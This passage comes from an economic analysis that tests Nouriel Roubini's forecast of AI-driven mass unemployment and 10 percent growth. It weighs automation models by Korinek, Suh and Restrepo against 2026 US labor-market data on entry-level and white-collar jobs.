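Roubini's dates look close to the consensus, but the panel and the researchers were estimating when machines will be able to do the work, while he is predicting when employers will actually use them for it. For him to be right, machines need to be able to do most jobs well before 2050, so that employers have time to adopt them.

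### The 47 percent estimate of 2013

An earlier estimate shows how easily people confuse a machine's ability to do a job with the actual replacement of workers. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University calculated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerization. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used those labels to train a statistical model that estimated the probability of computerization for all 702 occupations in their data, based on nine job requirements such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They classified occupations above 70 percent as high risk.

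Frey and Osborne estimated that computers might be able to do 47 percent of jobs over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They said explicitly that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate, so the figure is not a prediction that 47 percent of jobs would disappear. Many retellings omitted both the unspecified period and this caveat.

Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the American figure at 9 percent. They looked at what individual workers did, and found that many people in occupations considered at high risk spent part of their time on tasks that were hard to automate. The United States added about 20 million payroll jobs in the decade after 2013. That growth is consistent with the 47 percent figure as an estimate of what could technically be automated, but would have been surprising if the figure were a forecast of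 unemployment.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up less well than their total. They gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but writers and application software developers only about 4 percent. Writing and programming were among the first things language models did well.

### How long employers take

In 1891, Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone exchange that could do an operator's main task. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began installing such exchanges around 1919 and retired its last manual one in 1978. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the delay and found that AT&T also had to change much of the rest of its business, which it had built around the operators.

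Factories were slow to electrify for a similar reason. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York, and they passed half only around 1920. According to the economic historian Paul David, factories had a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Much of the benefit of electricity came only when owners rebuilt the factories with a motor on each machine. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some economists expected AI to follow the same pattern, pointing to the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity.

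AI may well spread faster in offices than in manual work, because employers get it over the internet and agents can increasingly use the same programs as staff, so a firm needn't rebuild its systems first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6 percent of the tasks in a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for its predecessor. Price will hold back some uses. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judge that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, although cheaper models could do some of them. Robots will probably spread more slowly than software, since somebody has to build, install and repair every one.

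Whether Roubini's timeline holds therefore depends mostly on when AI can do whole jobs cheaply. If AI could do most office jobs by 2035, employers would have 11 to 16 years to adopt it, which is fast compared with the adoption of electricity but plausible for software. If AI reaches that point only in 2050, the median expert forecast for AGI, they would have a year at most.

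## If machines could do most jobs, would most people be out of work?

Mass unemployment would not follow automatically. In most economic models, people keep working even after machines can do everything they do, but for less money, sometimes very little. Whether low pay then leads to unemployment depends on what wages workers will accept and the law allows.

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", though he expected it to be only "a temporary phase of maladjustment". Roubini concedes in *The AI Threat* that Keynes has been largely right so far.

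### Why there are still jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed the standard explanation, treat every job as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In their model, automation affects workers through displacement, higher productivity and new tasks.

Suppose an insurance company employs 100 people to handle claims, and software starts reading the forms, which was half of their work. If the number of claims stays the same, the company needs only 50 people, and the other 50 are displaced. But handling a claim now costs less, so the company can cut its prices and sell more policies, which brings in more claims. If claims doubled, all 100 people would keep their jobs. Customers who save money on insurance also spend it elsewhere, so other businesses hire. Finally, the company may need people for work that didn't exist before, such as investigating suspicious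 claims that the software flags.

People who doubt that AI will destroy jobs often cite the productivity effect, calling it the Jevons paradox, as BigGo Finance notes. When something gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry ends up hiring. This happens with only some products. When tractors made farming cheaper, Americans did not eat enough extra food to keep farmhands employed.

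Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement by automation reduced demand for American labor by about 0.5 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks added about as much back. Over the next 30 years, displacement reduced demand by about 0.7 percent a year, and new tasks added back only half of that. They worry most about "so-so technologies" such as self-checkout machines, which replace workers without making anything much cheaper. A highly productive machine can be better for workers than a mediocre one, provided that it leaves them work to do.

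David Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles to see when each title first appeared. They found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. Some of these jobs, such as wind turbine technician, came from new technology. Others, such as mental-health counselor, came from changes in what people wanted and could afford. Many of these workers would otherwise have stayed in older kinds of job, so the figure doesn't mean that 60 percent would have been unemployed. Autor and colleagues also found that automation has reduced demand for labor more strongly since about 1980, while the added demand from technologies that help workers has not grown to match.

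Technology can create enough work to offset the jobs it replaces for decades and then stop doing so, as happened with bank tellers. Roubini repeats Autor's account of cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers a branch needed but led banks to open more branches. Then customers began to bank on their phones. The number of tellers in the United States has fallen by more than a third since about 2010.

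### Workers and horses

Roubini responds to this history by arguing that AI could do the new jobs too. He borrows a comparison from the Harvard economist Wassily Leontief, who likened workers to the horses that engines had replaced. Leontief argued in 1982 that computers were taking over mental work just as engines had taken over physical work.

The history of horses fits Roubini's forecast well. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to 21 million, even as railroads took over long-distance transport. Trains brought more goods to the station, and horses had to haul them the rest of the way. Then trucks and tractors took over the remaining work, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left. Someone in 1900 could have pointed to 60 years of evidence that machines created work for horses. Roubini likewise expects demand for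 workers to rise for a few years before it falls.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work down into very small tasks and argue that new jobs only recombine tasks that people could already do. Writing prompts for AI, for instance, was a new job a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what to ask for, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If machines can do each task in a new job, they can do that job as soon as it exists.

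This argument is a strong answer to anyone who treats the 60 percent figure as a guarantee. But it holds only if machines can do every one of the small tasks, including the physical ones and those that need the kind of judgment AI agents lacked in the research experiments. As long as machines can't do some of these tasks, new jobs can still form around them.

Workers also differ from horses in that they vote, own property and buy things from one another. But an observation the economic historian Gregory Clark made about horses also applies to workers. There was always some wage at which the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

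### The two-dollar wage

Clark's observation bears on the best-known argument that people will keep their jobs, which is based on David Ricardo's theory of trade. Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The gains depend on comparative advantage, meaning what each country gives up to make a product. Applied to AI, the argument is that computing power is scarce, so using it for one job means not using it for another. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the common comparison of people to ants. Even an AI as far above people as people are above ants might find it useful to trade with people, because its time would have better uses.

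Suppose that in one hour, an AI running on a particular chip can draft 10 contracts or answer 20 customer calls, while a person can draft 1 contract or answer 10 calls. If the AI spent half an hour answering 10 calls, it would give up 5 contracts, whereas the person would give up only 1 by answering them. A company that is short of chips should therefore have the AI draft contracts and employ the person to answer calls, even though the AI is better at both.

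Comparative advantage can keep people in work without protecting their wages. If the chip costs $4 an hour to rent, the company can get 10 calls answered for $2, so it won't pay a person more than $2 for the hour they take to answer 10 calls. This limit rises and falls with the price of computing. If the chip cost $100 an hour, the person could earn up to $50 an hour, and if it cost 40 cents, no more than 20 cents.

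A full-time worker on $2 an hour would earn about $4,000 a year. Most American employers could not legally offer such a job, because the federal minimum wage is $7.25. The worker would be unemployed under the current law, and if Congress abolished the minimum wage, might have a job but still be unable to pay the rent. Either way, the worker would need other income, so wages may matter more than the unemployment rate for Roubini's argument about a basic income. "There will be jobs for people, but who will want them?" he wrote in his essay, which comes close to making this point.

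The example leaves out prices, though. Machines that cheap would also make many goods cheaper, so $2 would buy more than it does now. It might buy plenty of software and clothing but little housing, since machines can't make land where people want to live. Economists have to model the whole economy to find out what happens to living standards.

### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do harder tasks. The economy needs all the tasks done, so a shortage of work on some of them holds back everything else.

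Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. When machines take over a task, the economy produces more, and the tasks that only people can do become more valuable. But the displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, which makes each worker's labor less valuable. At first the gain is larger and wages rise, but later the crowding outweighs it and wages fall. Building more machines raises wages because labor becomes scarce again relative to machines.

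In the model, people stop being scarce, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, once the automated share of tasks passes K/(K + L). Here L is the number of workers and K is the stock of machines, measured by how many workers it could replace. If the machines could replace as many workers as there are, the threshold is one half. If they could replace ten times as many, it is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

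Wages can fall abruptly. In one of their calculations, which assumes ten times as much machine capacity as labor, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent. So decades of rising pay would not be good evidence that automation is safe for workers.

They simulated four scenarios for the future:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
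|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, while some stay out of reach | Collapse, then start to recover in about year 9 |

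The baseline AGI scenario is the closest to Roubini's forecast. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent under business as usual. The starting values imply that the wage falls by almost two thirds. It then stays at that level while the economy doubles about every four years.

Wages can also fall without complete automation. Korinek's overview of the scenarios, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), explains that this can happen if automation outpaces the building of new capital. In the "bout of automation" scenario, wages can recover once companies have built enough machines, because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck again.

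Wages could also recover if AI speeds up research, because faster technological progress would increase what a person produces in an hour. In that version of the model, wages grow again after the collapse, although workers get a shrinking share of total income.

A government could instead slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculated the policy that would maximize wage growth in the baseline AGI scenario. It leaves automation unrestricted for 14 years, then restricts it so that wages keep growing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost everything it could have produced.

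Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. If land, minerals and the like account for a tenth of production, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, because the shortage limits how many machines companies can build. An economy growing as fast as Roubini expects would probably reach such limits sooner.

All these results come from models with identical workers. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while pay collapses for everyone whose skills machines can match. That resembles Roubini's November forecast of extreme inequality.

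### Restrepo's world with unlimited computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, looks further ahead. He asks what people would do if AI, with robots for physical work, could do every kind of work given enough computing power, and if computing power kept growing without limit.

His answer depends on what he calls bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing. He suggests energy production, science and logistics as examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it. His possible examples are hospitality, the arts and academic economics.

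Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, despite comparative advantage. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people did all the delivery. The energy supply would grow every year with the supply of computing, but deliveries would stay roughly fixed because the number of people does. Deliveries would hold the economy back until it paid to use machines for them too. People could still make deliveries alongside the machines, but only at a wage equal to the cost of the computing they saved, as with the two-dollar wage above.

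The limit also applies to supplementary work. People keep such work because they cost less than the machines that could do it. If a waiter cost more than a machine that could do the same job, the restaurant would buy one.

Because the economy keeps growing after pay stops growing, the labor share, the part of national income paid for work, falls toward zero. Restrepo shows that this share is at most H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work and Q is the computing power of all the machines. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for getting such striking predictions from such a general model.

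Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of when this would matter. He puts a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and the world's computers at about 10^21. Eight billion brains therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computers' capacity. If computing power doubled every year, the machines would catch up in 13 to 23 years, and the labor share could then be at most one half. Ten years later it would be at most 0.1%. If computing power doubled every two years, all of this would take twice as long. The range for the brain is too wide for the calculation to show whether Roubini's date is right, but the calculation does suggest that Restrepo's distant future need not be centuries away.

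The pain of the transition depends on what limits automation. If the techniques exist but computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise along the way. If computing power is plentiful but the technique for automating an occupation is missing, the whole occupation can suddenly lose its wage premium when someone invents it.

Encouragingly, Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He argues that they could always set up a zone without AI and work as they used to. If workers earned more in the zone than outside it, moving them there would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient.

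Restrepo's result and Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages can both be true, because the two papers make different comparisons. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power and whose only resource is people. Korinek and Suh begin with an economy in which machines already do about 60 percent of tasks and raise wages to almost three times what people could earn unaided. In the collapse, wages fall back to the unaided level. But real workers in a zone without AI would still need land, buildings and machinery, and the owners could charge the AI companies more for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument breaks down when other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

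Neither paper predicts unemployment. Both assume that wages adjust until everybody has work, so a worker whom nobody would hire at today's pay works for less. The papers do support Roubini's view that most people could no longer live on their wages, and Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of computing as a remedy.

Without wages, most households would have little to live on. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports American inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

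### Work that customers want a person to do

The biggest exception may be jobs that people prefer to have humans do. Fortune (2025) reported that even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who told an interviewer to expect 99 percent unemployment, makes an exception for these jobs. For his forecast to be right, there would have to be very few of them.

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people would still want humans to do even if machines could do it, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. But those three occupations employ well under 1 percent of American workers, and machines may replace even them. Keeping human judges would be hard to justify if AI judges proved much fairer, and robots might become impossible to tell from people.

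Fortune (2026) made this kind of work sound much safer than Restrepo does in his paper. It reported that he argues most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. He writes only that much of today's work "may never be automated", and calls this an "intriguing possibility". He also doubts that the human touch is priceless. He argues that few people would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that was as good as the world's best therapists, available at any hour and never tired.

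He is probably right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. His argument is weaker where customers want a human to do the work. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, and people still pay to watch humans play. No amount of computing can supply a human opponent, so the two-dollar limit doesn't apply, though chess supports very few careers.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how large this demand could become, but current employment gives a rough idea. Hotels, restaurants and entertainment employ about 17 million Americans, health care and social assistance about 23 million, and education about 14 million. Much of this work is done out of customers' sight, in kitchens and billing departments. Roubini expects machines to take over some of the face-to-face work too, including nursing elderly people.

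At 80 percent unemployment, only about 34 million of the roughly 170 million people in the labor force would have jobs. To reach that point, the country would have to lose every job outside those three sectors and more than a third of the jobs inside them. That would be extreme even if machines became very capable.

Demand for human service could also grow as people get richer. In an economy four times the present size, which Roubini's growth path implies by 2050, a tenth of output would equal 40 percent of today's output. Pay now makes up roughly 60 percent of output, so if Americans spent that tenth entirely on other people's labor, it would employ about two thirds of today's workforce at today's average pay. They might not choose to, and if a few shareholders had most of the income, the number of these jobs would depend largely on how many servants, tutors and musicians they wanted. A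 basic income would give everyone else money to spend on such services, and so might create jobs for some of the people it is meant to support.

### When 80 percent unemployment would follow

According to BigGo Finance, Roubini said in November, "Unless we all become superintelligent, an 80% unemployment rate is possible". Economic theory suggests that several other things would have to happen for unemployment to rise that high.

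For most people to be out of work, machines would have to do nearly all physical work, not just office work. Otherwise displaced office workers would compete for manual jobs and push down the pay for them. Growiec and colleagues think physical work may take longer to automate than mental work, which would help manual workers for a time. Machines would also have to do most new jobs as soon as they appeared, and customers would have to accept machines for most services that people now provide in person.

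For most people to be out of work, computing and robots would have to become so cheap that most people could earn only a few dollars an hour. Scarce chips or expensive robots would keep wages up even if machines could do every job.

Low wages would not necessarily leave most people out of work. Growiec and colleagues leave open whether they would, partly because some people may be willing to work for any wage. But a minimum wage would rule out the worst-paid jobs, and many people with savings or benefits would turn down low-paid work.

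Most people would be out of work only if employers and governments also kept working hours the same. If the economy needed only a fifth of today's human labor, it could employ one person in five for 40 hours a week, or everyone for 8 hours, with no unemployment. Keynes expected a much shorter working week, though he overestimated how far hours would fall. An 8-hour week at a low wage would still leave most people needing another income.

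Roubini presents the basic income as a response to mass joblessness, but it would also cause some joblessness if wages were very low. Somebody with no other income might take a job at $2 an hour, but few people would if the government already paid them enough to live on.

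## Do job figures show the change beginning?

National job figures show no mass replacement of workers so far. Employment has fallen among young people in office jobs that AI can partly do, mostly because employers are hiring fewer young workers. AI is a plausible cause, but nobody has established how much of the decline it explains.

### The national totals

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions also took 78,000 jobs off the gains for September and October. The November loss means little by itself, because a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics'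 release for October, *The Employment Situation* (2026). But growth had already been slow, averaging 48,000 jobs a month over the 12 months before October.

Unemployment nevertheless fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November, because people left the labor force. A year earlier, unemployment was 4.6 percent and labor force participation was 62.5 percent, according to Haver Analytics. Participation has since fallen to 61.8 percent, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). If participation had stayed at 62.5 percent and the same number of people had jobs, unemployment would be about 5.1 percent.

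Part of the fall in participation may be statistical, because the Bureau updates its population estimates each January and reports little net change in participation since then. Retirement also lowers participation. The share of adults with a job is a better test of Roubini's forecast, and it has barely moved. It was 59.3 percent in November, down from about 59.6 percent a year earlier. If unemployment reached 80 percent, the share would be near 13 percent.

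Economists disagree about whether this is a strong job market. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November figures "awesomely strong", arguing that almost everyone who wants a job has one and employers can't find more people. But hourly wages rose 3.0 percent over the year, to $38.10, while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than before. If workers were that scarce, employers would probably have had to raise pay more.

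Total hours worked in the private sector rose 1.3 percent in the year to October. They would be falling if machines were replacing workers on a large scale. Productivity, the output from each hour of work, should also grow faster if AI is doing more of the work. Roubini's forecast starts from productivity growth of 1.9 percent a year. A single quarter is weak evidence of a change in that trend, since the official figure can swing widely. It reached an annual rate of about 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

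### The missing white-collar jobs

The national totals could hide losses in office work, where AI is most useful. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should, according to a November 2026 estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarized the findings for Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*.

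The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for a little under half of the gap. The rest is jobs that would have been added if the trend had continued. "They're not being hired in the first place," the researchers wrote of the missing workers.

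Office work can shrink without unemployment rising, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, and a graduate who can't find an office job may take one of those instead. That graduate is employed, though perhaps at lower pay and in work that makes little use of the degree.

The estimate depends on the trend used for comparison. The labor force shrank by about 1 million over the past year, which would leave employment in many occupations below the old trend even without AI. The starting point also matters, because by April 2023 many companies had more office staff than they needed after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Interest rates had also risen sharply, which discourages firms from expanding. The researchers say that over-hiring and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap.

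They also looked at job advertisements, which give more direct evidence about AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. This difference suggests that AI played a part, but it is small. In an industry where entry-level jobs had averaged 20 percent of postings, they would now make up between 18.4 and 19.4 percent.

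### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks and divided them into five groups.

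From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The economists say that employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

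Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The missing young workers would make up only about 1 percent of the jobs in the sample.

Several details fit AI as the cause. Firms have been hiring fewer young workers for exposed jobs, not dismissing them at a higher rate. To compare occupations, the economists also drew on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Young workers' employment weakened in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the AI, but not where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

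Education is the biggest complication. Before any adjustment, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. The difference fell to 9 points when the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. Chance could produce a difference of that size. Much of the gap might therefore come from a poor job market for graduates in general.

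The job market for young college graduates was getting worse before ChatGPT. A research summary by All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, describes a study by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. They found that young college graduates' advantage over high school graduates in avoiding unemployment had shrunk to its smallest since the late 1970s, mainly because college graduates had been finding jobs more slowly for decades.

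But adjusting for education could hide a real effect of AI. Language models are good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, so graduates may be losing jobs because the models can supply the same knowledge. The Stanford economists also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which a slump confined to graduates would not explain.

The timing also casts doubt on the AI explanation. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP, that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. It was the 34th year-on-year fall in a row, so the decline began in October 2023. At that time, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. AI can hardly have replaced many junior employees by then, although some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected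 it to.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement* that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. The sample includes few very small firms and too many workers in exposed occupations. They describe their results as patterns and don't claim that AI caused them. Still, the gap widened for a year after researchers first reported it, so it is less likely to be a fluke, and AI has probably contributed to it.

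### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, 21 percent of the total, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 中财网. That was 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

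Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, showed that total announced cuts fell by 41 percent over the same period, to 692,510. Much of that fall has nothing to do with AI. Government cuts dropped by 92 percent, from nearly 300,000 to about 24,000, which accounts for more than half of the decline. The smaller total makes AI's share look larger. If employers had announced as many cuts as in 2025, the same number of AI cuts would have been 12 percent of the total.

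The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed about 1,300 job cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 through automation.

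That example also shows a problem with the count. An announcement in 2026 may describe jobs that will disappear over several years, or plans that the company later drops. The count misses most layoffs, because employers dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month and announce few of the dismissals publicly. It also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire, who seem to be the main group affected so far.

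Employers' stated reasons are not very reliable either. A chief executive who cuts staff because sales are weak, or because the company hired too many people in 2021, has good reason to blame AI, since investors tend to prefer an efficient company to a struggling one. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible check from Challenger's firm and the labor-data company Lightcast, which is that a layoff plan that cites AI should name the work that AI changes. A company that fears a public backlash may also do the opposite, replacing people with AI and calling it restructuring.

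Even if the count is accurate, the 142,393 cuts amount to fewer than one for every 1,000 Americans with a job. Employers' announced hiring plans, meanwhile, rose 36 percent in 2026.

### Evidence that AI has changed little so far

Some studies have found almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours, and reported in 2025 that chatbots had practically no effect on either. The same year, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the American mix of occupations was not changing much faster than it had after earlier technologies such as the internet. Both studies cover the period before AI agents could do hours of work on their own, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

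More recent figures show growth in some of the work that AI is supposed to threaten. Professional and business services added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That count starts from a low point, while the Burning Glass report's starts from April 2023, near the end of the hiring boom, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. The Bureau's category also includes temporary workers and office cleaners. The information industry, which covers publishing and much of software, was still losing jobs. People with at least a bachelor's degree had an unemployment rate of just 2.6 percent.

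Most companies have not yet made much money from AI. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88 percent of organizations around the world used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 39 percent reported any effect on operating profit. Companies that gain little from AI have little reason to replace staff with it. The delay between adopting AI and profiting from it could be temporary, as it was when factories adopted electric motors.

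High interest rates and inflation could also explain weak hiring, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) favored that explanation. When firms hire and dismiss few people, workers who already have jobs are fairly safe, but people looking for their first job suffer most. A general slowdown could therefore produce some of the pattern in the payroll data without AI.

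### Why today's unemployment says little about 2050

Low unemployment in 2026 does not count against Roubini's prediction, because he expects demand for workers to rise for a few years before it falls. Today's job figures could be the same whether unemployment eventually reaches 80 percent or 4 percent.

Current job figures do not particularly support Roubini's prediction. AI investment has helped manufacturing, which added about 100,000 jobs between December 2025 and October 2026, but total hiring is weak. If office work has already begun to decline, it has done so sooner than he predicted.

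Roubini's forecast implies that the change will be unmistakable once it comes. If the share of adults with a job stayed near 59 percent until 2035 and then fell to 13 percent by 2050, it would drop by about 3 percentage points a year. In the recession that began at the end of 2007, it fell by a little over 4 points in two years. Roubini's forecast would then require a drop of that size about every year and a half for 15 years, with no recovery in between.

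If Roubini is right, some figures should change before the unemployment rate does. Entry-level jobs should shrink first, because companies can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone. Pay in occupations exposed to AI should then fall behind pay elsewhere, since the economic models predict that wages will fall before unemployment rises. A larger share of national income should go to the owners of machines. People between 25 and 54 should also begin to leave the labor force. Most people that age are neither studying nor retired, so their participation rate is a better guide than the rate for all adults.

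| Early indicator | Latest value | What would support Roubini's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations | Down 3 percent in the year to July 2026 | The decline spreads to workers in their thirties and forties |
| Pay in exposed occupations | No clear effect on base pay by June 2026 | Pay falls behind that in other occupations |
| Productivity growth | 1.9 percent a year in Roubini's forecast | A lasting rise toward 3 percent by 2030 |
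| Labor share in nonfarm businesses | 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025 | A faster fall while productivity growth rises |
| Participation at ages 25 to 54 | Just under 84 percent in late 2025 | A fall of several points without a recession |

A change in only one of these measures would prove little. The labor share was already at its lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been falling since about 2000, long before companies used language models. Participation at ages 25 to 54 also drops in ordinary recessions. Rising productivity together with falling pay and participation would be stronger evidence. In a recession, companies lay people off because they are selling less, but if Roubini is right, they will produce and sell more while employing fewer people.

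## Could the US economy grow 10 percent a year by 2050?

The US economy could in theory grow 10 percent a year, but only if machines did nearly all work, including research and building more machines. No rich country has sustained that rate, and most economists expect much slower growth even if AI advances very quickly. This matters because Roubini relies on growth to make redistribution affordable.

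### What the growth path adds up to

Suppose growth climbs steadily from about 2.5 percent now to 4, 6 and 10 percent on Roubini's dates. The table compares the result, after inflation, with constant growth of 2.5 percent.

| Year | Growth on Roubini's path | Size of the economy (2026 = 1) | Size at a constant 2.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5 percent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2030 | 4 percent | 1.1 | 1.1 |
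| 2040 | 6 percent | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2050 | 10 percent | 4.0 | 1.8 |

At 10 percent annual growth, output doubles about every seven years, compared with every 28 years at 2.5 percent. About 70 percent of the increase in output on Roubini's path therefore comes in the 2040s.

Growth could fall well short of 10 percent and still make the country much richer. If growth reached 4 percent in 2030 and stayed there, the economy would be about 2.5 times its present size by 2050. If it reached 6 percent in 2040 and stayed there, the economy would be 3.3 times its present size by 2050. Roubini's case for redistribution could therefore hold even if his 10 percent forecast is wrong.

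### Why Roubini expects a boom

Roubini told a forum in Hong Kong that about 15 technologies, including AI, semiconductors, humanoid robots and space exploration, amount to a "Cambrian explosion" of innovation, according to Sylvia Ma in *US, China seen as top AI beneficiaries in new growth forecast*. In his Social Europe column *Trump Can't Kill the Boom*, he adds that the United States leads the world in ten of the 12 industries he thinks will define the future. He also points to the surge of investment in AI since ChatGPT came out.

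Roubini estimates that technology outweighs bad policy by four to one, adding two percentage points to growth while bad policy subtracts half a point. Bloomberg Government reported that he expects the Trump administration's disruptive policies, from immigration limits to attacks on the central bank's independence, to reduce growth by at most that half point.

The ratio depends on the two points, which Roubini assumes. *Reaffirms American Exceptionalism Will Continue*, a page on his website, introduces both numbers in the ratio with the word "suppose". If technology added only half a point, bad policy would cancel it out. On his own figures, growth would be 3.5 percent (2 percent plus two points minus half a point), not 4.

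The calculation also stops at 2030. Growth will be "much higher in the 2030s", according to the same page, but a wave of promising inventions doesn't explain why growth should reach 10 percent instead of, say, 5. To explain that, Roubini needs a reason why AI would differ from earlier technologies, and there is one in growth theory.

### How machines could speed up growth

Economists usually divide growth into three parts. If owners of capital receive 40 percent of national income and workers 60 percent, then roughly:

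growth of output = growth of productivity + 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labor

Capital here means machines, buildings and software. Productivity means how much the economy produces from a given amount of capital and labor. If productivity grows by 1 percent a year, capital by 2.5 percent and labor by 0.5 percent, output grows by 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3 percent, which is close to the current rate.

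The supply of workers limits growth in this economy, because extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If the workforce stayed constant and capital grew as fast as output, growth of 10 percent a year would require productivity to rise by 6 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent now.

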